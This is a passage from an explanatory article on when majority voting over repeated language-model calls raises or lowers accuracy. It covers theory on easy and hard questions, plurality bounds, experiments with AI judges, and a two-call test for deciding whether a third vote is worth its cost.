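| 70% at skill 0.9, 30% at skill 0.4 | 0.789 | 0.700 |
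| 58% always right, 21% at skill 0.6, 21% at skill 0.2 | 0.738 | 0.792 |
| 49% always right, 51% at skill 0.51 | 0.754 | 1.000 |

Results for a few panel sizes also cannot show what accuracy tends to as the number of votes grows. A panel of eleven is right with probability 0.527 when each vote is right with probability 0.51, and with probability 0.473 when each vote is right with probability 0.49. Telling these accuracies apart would take many questions, but the limit is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

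A curve can also turn more than once. As the panel grows, questions nearer to one half have more influence on the curve's direction, and accuracy changes direction if their imbalance has the opposite sign. If there are finitely many levels of skill, the uncancelled questions nearest to one half eventually determine the direction, and the curve stops turning. Liu constructs a set with infinitely many levels that approach one half and alternate between easy and hard. Each level is much rarer than the one before, so each dominates over its own range of panel sizes and the curve turns infinitely often. A real test cannot produce such a curve because it has finitely many questions.

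The rises and falls of an accuracy curve add up to at most one half, however often it turns. On a single easy question, accuracy only rises, from q to 1, and on a hard one it only falls, from q to 0, so either change is at most one half. Accuracy on the whole set is an average over questions, so its total movement can't exceed the average movement on single questions. If 60% of the questions are easy with skill 0.9 and 40% are hard with skill 0.4, that average is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. The curve moves by only 0.148, rising by 0.024 and then falling by 0.124, because gains on easy questions partly cancel losses on hard ones.

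### Three or more possible answers

Most of the questions in these experiments have more than two possible answers, and the panel then usually decides by plurality. The correct answer can win with less than half the votes, so a question can be easy even if the model usually gets it wrong, as long as the correct answer is more likely than each wrong one. If there are K possible answers and the wrong ones are all equally likely, skill only needs to exceed 1/K, which is 0.25 for four answers and 0.1 for ten.

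Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove bounds on how quickly plurality settles on an answer. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and p′ the probability of a wrong one. If p is greater than every p′, a panel of n votes fails with probability at most

Σ exp(−n(√p − √p′)²), summed over the wrong answers

Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers has probability 0.2. A single vote is usually wrong, but by the theorem a panel of 100 votes is right at least 90% of the time. If instead some wrong answer has a probability p′ higher than the correct answer's probability p, a panel of n votes is right with probability at most exp(−n(√p′ − √p)²). For one of the claims in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the correct verdict had probability 0.34 and a wrong one had 0.56, so 100 votes would give the correct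 verdict at most 6.5% of the time.

Skill alone therefore no longer determines whether voting helps. Liu shows this with three possible answers, comparing a case where all the wrong votes go to one answer with a case where each wrong vote is equally likely to go to either wrong answer. The table applies this comparison to a skill of 0.4. The panel breaks ties at random.

| Votes | Accuracy if all wrong votes agree | Accuracy if wrong votes split between two answers |
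|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.447 |
| Limit | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With three votes, splitting the wrong votes between different answers changes accuracy only through ties. The three votes all go to different answers with probability 6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.216. The correct answer wins a third of these ties, which adds 0.072 to the panel's accuracy. If all the wrong votes agreed, these panels would have two wrong votes against one right one and would be wrong.

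With three possible answers, odd panels can tie, so the rule that adding a voter to an odd panel leaves accuracy unchanged when ties are broken at random no longer holds. The proof assumed that a lead always survives the removal of a random member. But if a panel of four splits 2–1–1, removing one of the two who agree leaves a three-way tie. When the correct answer is the most likely one, the leading answer in such a split is right more often than a random pick among the three, so the fourth vote raises accuracy, here from 0.424 to 0.438.

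Real models rarely spread their wrong answers this evenly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match when one model answers eight times. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options, the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 models was between 61% and 77%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly. On a test with ten options, the rate was between 59% and 77%, compared with 11% for an even spread. So on the questions these models get wrong, the calculation for two possible answers is closer to the truth than the number of options suggests.

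### Newer models

Later experiments confirm that voting divides questions in this way, but average accuracy often rises anyway. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. Going from one vote to 64 raised average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama-3-8B. The same change lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for the Qwen model and on 65.7% for the Llama model.

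Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most questions, because a hard question often has little accuracy to lose. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 on a question where the model has skill 0.2, but it can raise accuracy by 0.6 on one where the model has skill 0.4 and its wrong votes are scattered. The largest loss on any question was 47 percentage points for the Qwen model and 46 for the Llama model, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. The result also depends on which questions are used. On the 151 that Bahuguna had reserved for confirming the result, voting left the Qwen model's accuracy unchanged at 0.318.

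Voting only on the easy questions would avoid the losses. Choosing the best of seven panel sizes for each question with hindsight would give the two models accuracies of 0.486 and 0.440, although these figures are somewhat optimistic because Bahuguna used the same answers to choose the sizes and to score them. Easy questions are difficult to identify without the correct answers. When at least three quarters of the Qwen model's votes agreed, their answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For the Llama model the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when fewer than half its votes agreed. Bahuguna tried accepting the most common of eight answers if at least 75% of them agreed and using 64 votes otherwise. This saved about a third of the calls but did not improve accuracy.

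Fewer questions are hard for a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Qwen3 can answer with or without this reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two settings in the same model. Out of 1,171 problems from five tests, Althoubi counted those on which fewer than half of the model's eight answers were right. Their average share across two model sizes and the five tests was 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it. With reasoning, however, wrong answers to the same question coincided more often in all ten comparisons. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer questions on which voting can do harm, but makes the remaining errors harder to outvote.

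Althoubi also compared one vote with eight on 500 mathematics problems, this time for four reasoning and four non-reasoning models. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and by 3.5 points for the others. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. The reasoning models gained fewer points because they were already right about 95% of the time with a single vote.

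The benefit has a limit for stronger models too. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* that generating many solutions and using a majority vote to help choose among them improved the performance of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on olympiad mathematics problems, but only up to a point. Bahuguna cites a study in which Zhang and colleagues gave reworded versions of financial questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors were on questions where they gave largely the same answer whatever the wording. More votes would be unlikely to correct such errors.

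Accuracy levels off because the plurality vote converges on the model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that the vote usually settles within a few dozen calls, after which more calls add cost and can make the result worse. The number of calls needed depends on how many questions are close to the dividing line. In the set with skills of 0.9 and 0.4, it takes 95 votes for accuracy to come within 0.01 of its limit.

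Average accuracy can also fall with models other than GPT-3.5. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy rises and then falls when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judges coding work by repeated vote. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also finds that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. A newer model can still lose accuracy through voting if its chance of being right is just under one half on enough questions, even when it answers most of the others correctly.

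## Deciding whether more calls to an AI judge will help

AI judges are language models that grade the work of other systems. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, describes them as increasingly the default way for companies to evaluate AI systems, often with several judges at once. Each extra vote requires another paid call, which may not improve overall accuracy because voting helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones.

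### Marking coding work with up to nine votes

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested six judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, whose accuracy rises and then falls. Each judge read a record, averaging about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), of an AI agent's work on a programming task. It then decided whether the agent had met one criterion, such as reading a file before editing it. The judges marked about 170 criteria nine times each, and the researchers compared their answers with human labels.

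The score is balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on criteria the agent met with accuracy on criteria it didn't. The researchers calculated it for four categories of criteria and averaged the results. The table gives the change relative to a single vote, in percentage points.

| Votes | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
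| 3 | +0.6 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| 5 | −0.1 | +4.3 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| 7 | −1.3 | +4.5 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| 9 | −3.6 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +0.6 |

Five judges did better with nine votes than with one, and most of their gain came from the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B improved slightly with three votes, then got worse as more votes were added. When the same judges marked research reports instead of coding work, voting changed their scores by between −0.2 and +1.2 points.

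To explain the falling curve, the researchers divided the coding criteria by how often GPT-OSS-120B's nine calls were right. Fewer than half of the calls were right on 19.8% of the criteria. Accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine. Accuracy on the other 80.2% rose towards 100%, reaching 99.6% with seven votes.

The figures for nine votes follow from how the groups were formed. A criterion is in the hard group if at most four of its nine calls are right, which makes the majority wrong, so the hard group must score 0% and the easy group 100%. Chance also puts some criteria in the wrong group. If each call is right with probability 0.6, at most four of nine are right 27% of the time, and the criterion then counts as hard even though more votes would help. A fairer test would group the criteria using one set of calls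 and score them using another.

The drop in accuracy from seven votes to nine also depends on very few criteria. If the researchers drew the smaller panels from the same nine calls, adding the last two votes can change the result only where the calls split 5–4. Judging by the group accuracies, there are about five such criteria, three in the hard group and two in the easy one. The overall share of correct answers falls only from about 80.4% to 80.2%, while balanced accuracy falls by 2.3 points.

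Balanced accuracy can move this much because only 145 of the 843 criteria in the coding data are unmet. A sample of 170 has about 29 unmet criteria, or roughly seven per category, so changing the answer on one of them moves the score by nearly two points. The experiment shows that voting can reinforce a judge's mistakes, but it is weak evidence that nine votes are 3.6 points worse than one.

Other choices mattered more than the number of votes. Telling GPT-OSS-120B to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised its coding score by 8.5 points, though the same instruction lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Marking several criteria in one call saves money, but marking five coding criteria per call lowered every judge's score by between 18.7 and 35.4 points. Giving each of five criteria its own call is therefore a better use of five calls than asking the judge to mark all five criteria five times.

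### Three votes on legal documents

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit from voting when the task was to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They tested three language models and Jev, a system that chooses from a fixed list of answers, using one statement per contract and twelve calls per statement.

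For 30 contracts, the twelve requests were identical. For another 93, Zhang and colleagues varied what else the requests contained, such as other statements about the same contract. They then calculated the average accuracy of three-vote panels drawn from the twelve answers. An answer needed two votes to win, and three different answers counted as an error.

| System | 30 contracts, one vote (%) | 30 contracts, three votes (%) | 93 contracts, one vote (%) | 93 contracts, three votes (%) |
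|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.56 | 80.15 | 75.27 | 74.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.33 | 83.33 | 80.65 | 81.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.67 | 81.76 | 80.02 | 79.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.50 | 82.91 | 84.68 | 84.05 |

With varied requests on the first 30 contracts, voting raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points. All the changes, whether gains or losses, were small enough to be due to chance. The samples were also small (one contract out of 93 is 1.1 points), so the study can't rule out a modest benefit.

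Voting could change few decisions because the systems often gave the same answer every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer to all twelve identical requests on each of the 30 contracts, so voting could not change any of its decisions. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times on 84 of the 93 further contracts, so voting could affect only the other nine. Its answer was wrong on 17 of those 84, and these 17 contracts account for 74% of its errors.

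Agreement between calls was also a better sign of accuracy for one model than for the other. When all twelve answers agreed, they were right 92% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 80% of the time for Jev, whose answers agreed with each other more often.

Three votes cost three times as much as one when the requests are the same. A better model can be a better use of the money than extra votes. In a separate test with 17 statements per contract, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 5.2 points more accurate than Jev at about six times the cost. But Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about six times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash and was only 0.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

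### A test with two calls per question

Liu's two-call method can show in advance whether three votes will help. It needs a set of questions with known answers, and the judge answers each one twice. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Result of the two calls | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 68% |
| One right, one wrong | 24% |
| Both wrong | 8% |

A single call is right with probability 0.68 + 0.24/2 = 0.80. A third vote can change the outcome only when the first two disagree, so if s is the chance that the third call is right after a split, three votes have an accuracy of

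P(3) = 0.68 + 0.24 · s

A single call gets half of the split cases right. Three votes therefore beat one vote exactly when s is above one half.

Two calls put a lower bound on s but don't determine it. The first call is wrong on 20% of questions, and on 12% of all questions the first call is wrong and the second is right. After a wrong first call, the second is therefore right with probability 0.12/0.20 = 0.60. If the second call is right, the question looks easier than it did after the wrong call alone, so the chance that a third call is right is at least 0.60.

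After a right call, the next call is right with probability 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. If that second call is wrong, the question looks harder, so 0.85 is an upper limit on the chance that a third call is right. Three-vote accuracy must therefore lie between 0.68 + 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.824 and 0.68 + 0.24 × 0.85 = 0.884.

In general, let R be the share of questions with both calls right, D the share with exactly one right and W the share with both wrong. Then

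R + D²/(D + 2W) ≤ P(3) ≤ R + 2RD/(2R + D)

The lower limit on s is D/(D + 2W), which is above one half when D is greater than 2W. Three votes are therefore sure to be more accurate than one if exactly one of two calls is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. In the example, these rates are 24% and 8%, so voting helps whatever the mix of questions.

One call per question is not enough to establish whether voting will help, because voting can raise, lower or not change accuracy for the same single-call accuracy. A second call lets you measure how much of the error varies from call to call.

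The guarantee applies to the true shares, and estimates from a small sample can be far off. With the shares in the example, it takes about 350 labelled questions for D − 2W to be two standard errors above zero. Liu allows for sampling error by calculating the smallest gain over a region of plausible shares.

Both calls must also generate a new answer. If a service stores the first answer and returns it again, the calls will always agree, and repetition will look useless even if it would help. For questions with more than two possible answers, the lower limit still holds under plurality voting, but the upper limit may not, because the correct answer can then win with less than half the votes.

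### Why two calls can't predict very many votes

The limits are fairly close together for three votes but far apart for a very large panel. Each of these three mixes of questions would produce the example's 68%, 24% and 8%.

| Mix of questions | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% always right, 50% at skill 0.6 | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| 94% at skill 0.85, 6% always wrong | 0.884 | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.941 |
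| 69% at skill 0.93, 31% just below 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.692 |

The first mix has the lowest possible accuracy with three votes but the highest possible accuracy as the number of votes approaches infinity. In the third mix, accuracy rises at first but falls below the 0.80 of a single call when the number of votes is very large. By Liu's formula, the limiting accuracy can be anywhere from about 0.69 to 1.

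The range is so wide because two calls per question give only the average skill and its spread across questions. The limit depends on whether skill on the closest questions is just above or just below one half, which can't be determined from those two figures. Two calls per question can help a good deal in choosing between one vote and three, but estimating the accuracy of 101 votes takes many more.

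### Results on two test sets

Liu tested the method with three small models, Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, on two standard sets of yes-or-no questions. In QQP, the models judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, they judge whether a sentence answers a question. The table shows the gains from three votes, in percentage points, for three of the settings.

| Setting | Both right | Split | Both wrong | Gain guaranteed | Gain observed |
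|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on longer QQP questions | 46.7% | 37.6% | 15.7% | 0.70 | 3.22 |
| Phi on QNLI, wording varied | 59.7% | 28.8% | 11.5% | 0.72 | 4.65 |
| Qwen on QNLI, little randomness | 83.9% | 0.6% | 15.5% | None | 0.01 |

For Llama and Phi, splits were more than twice as common as double errors. The guaranteed minimum gains allow for sampling error at a joint confidence level of 95%. A third call on 1,024 of the questions then produced gains well above these minimums, as expected, because the minimums are calculated for the least favourable mix of questions.

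For Qwen, the test instead showed that three votes could add little. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which the first two calls disagree, since that would be the gain even if the third call were always right after a disagreement. Qwen's two calls disagreed on 51 of 8,192 questions, which limits the gain to about 0.3 points, or 0.46 after a cautious allowance for sampling error. Someone who needed a gain of half a point could rule out three votes without trying them.

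Voting can still help when a setting fails the test. None of the 18 settings with ordinary prompts passes, yet three votes raised accuracy in most of them, by up to 1.7 points. In these cases the two-call results are compatible with either a gain or a loss, and only a trial with more calls can show which occurs.

Voting can also be guaranteed to help at a poor setting. Llama and Phi ran at temperature 2, which makes answers very random, and voting removed some of the errors caused by that randomness. With its varied wording, Phi was right on 81.2% of the 1,024 questions after three votes, but a single call with one direct question was right on 84.3%. On QQP, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 lowered its single-call accuracy from 65.3% to 60.2%, and five votes recovered only about half of the loss.

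Comparing models by a single call can also mislead. On QNLI, Phi at temperature 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at temperature 0.2 with one call, but 1.04 points more accurate with five votes. A fair comparison gives each model the number of votes it will have in use and includes its best single-call setting.

### A third call only after a split

Adding a second vote does not improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. In the example, two votes are right with probability 0.68 + 0.12 = 0.80, the same as one. The second call is still useful because it shows where the judge's answers differ. When the two calls agree, their answer is right 68 times out of 76, or 89% of the time, but when they split, each answer has only a 50% chance of being right.

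The third call is worth making only if the first two disagree. If they agree, they already form a majority of three, so a third vote can't change the decision. This procedure is exactly as accurate as always taking three votes, 0.824 to 0.884 in the example, but needs only 2 + 0.24 = 2.24 calls on average. When the first two calls disagree less often, the procedure saves more calls, but the possible gain in accuracy from a third vote is also smaller.

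Suppose a call costs c and an error costs V. Moving from one call to this procedure adds 1.24 calls per question on average and prevents between 0.024 and 0.084 errors. The move is therefore certain to save money if V is above about 52c, and certain to lose money if V is below about 15c. The third call is better value for someone who already makes two calls to find doubtful cases. When those two calls disagree, a third raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.50 to between 0.60 and 0.85, so it is certain to save money if V is above 10c.

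When the two calls disagree, the question can also go to a person or a stronger model. A referee who was always right would raise accuracy to 0.92 in the example. Both calls were wrong on the remaining 8% of questions, and if there are only two possible answers, they would agree, so those questions wouldn't go to the referee.

Larger panels can stop early in the same way. A five-vote panel can stop as soon as one answer has three votes, and it will reach the same decisions as the full panel. With the shares in the example, this takes about 3.5 calls on average, whatever the mix of questions.

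However, calling the judge until one answer leads by two votes is more efficient than fixing the panel size in advance. At skill 0.7, each pair of calls agrees with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so this procedure takes 2/0.58 = 3.45 calls on average and is right with probability 0.49/0.58 = 0.845. Five votes with early stopping take 3.89 calls on average and are right with probability 0.837. The procedure always stops after an even number of calls, although odd panels are better when the size is fixed. It does slightly worse than five votes when the judge is usually wrong. At skill 0.3, it is right with probability 0.155, compared with 0.163 for five votes.

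Other methods stop when the answers seem to agree well enough, even if later votes could still reverse the result. Liu cites one such method, adaptive-consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2023. These methods save more calls but can change decisions. They also depend on agreement being a good sign of accuracy, which it wasn't for Bahuguna's two small models.

Making a third call only when the first two disagree saves money but can take longer. Three calls made at once take roughly as long as the slowest one, while a third call made after a split can't begin until the first two have finished. GPT-5.6 Terra typically took 11.6 seconds to judge all 17 statements about a contract in Zhang and colleagues' test, so a split would roughly double the wait.
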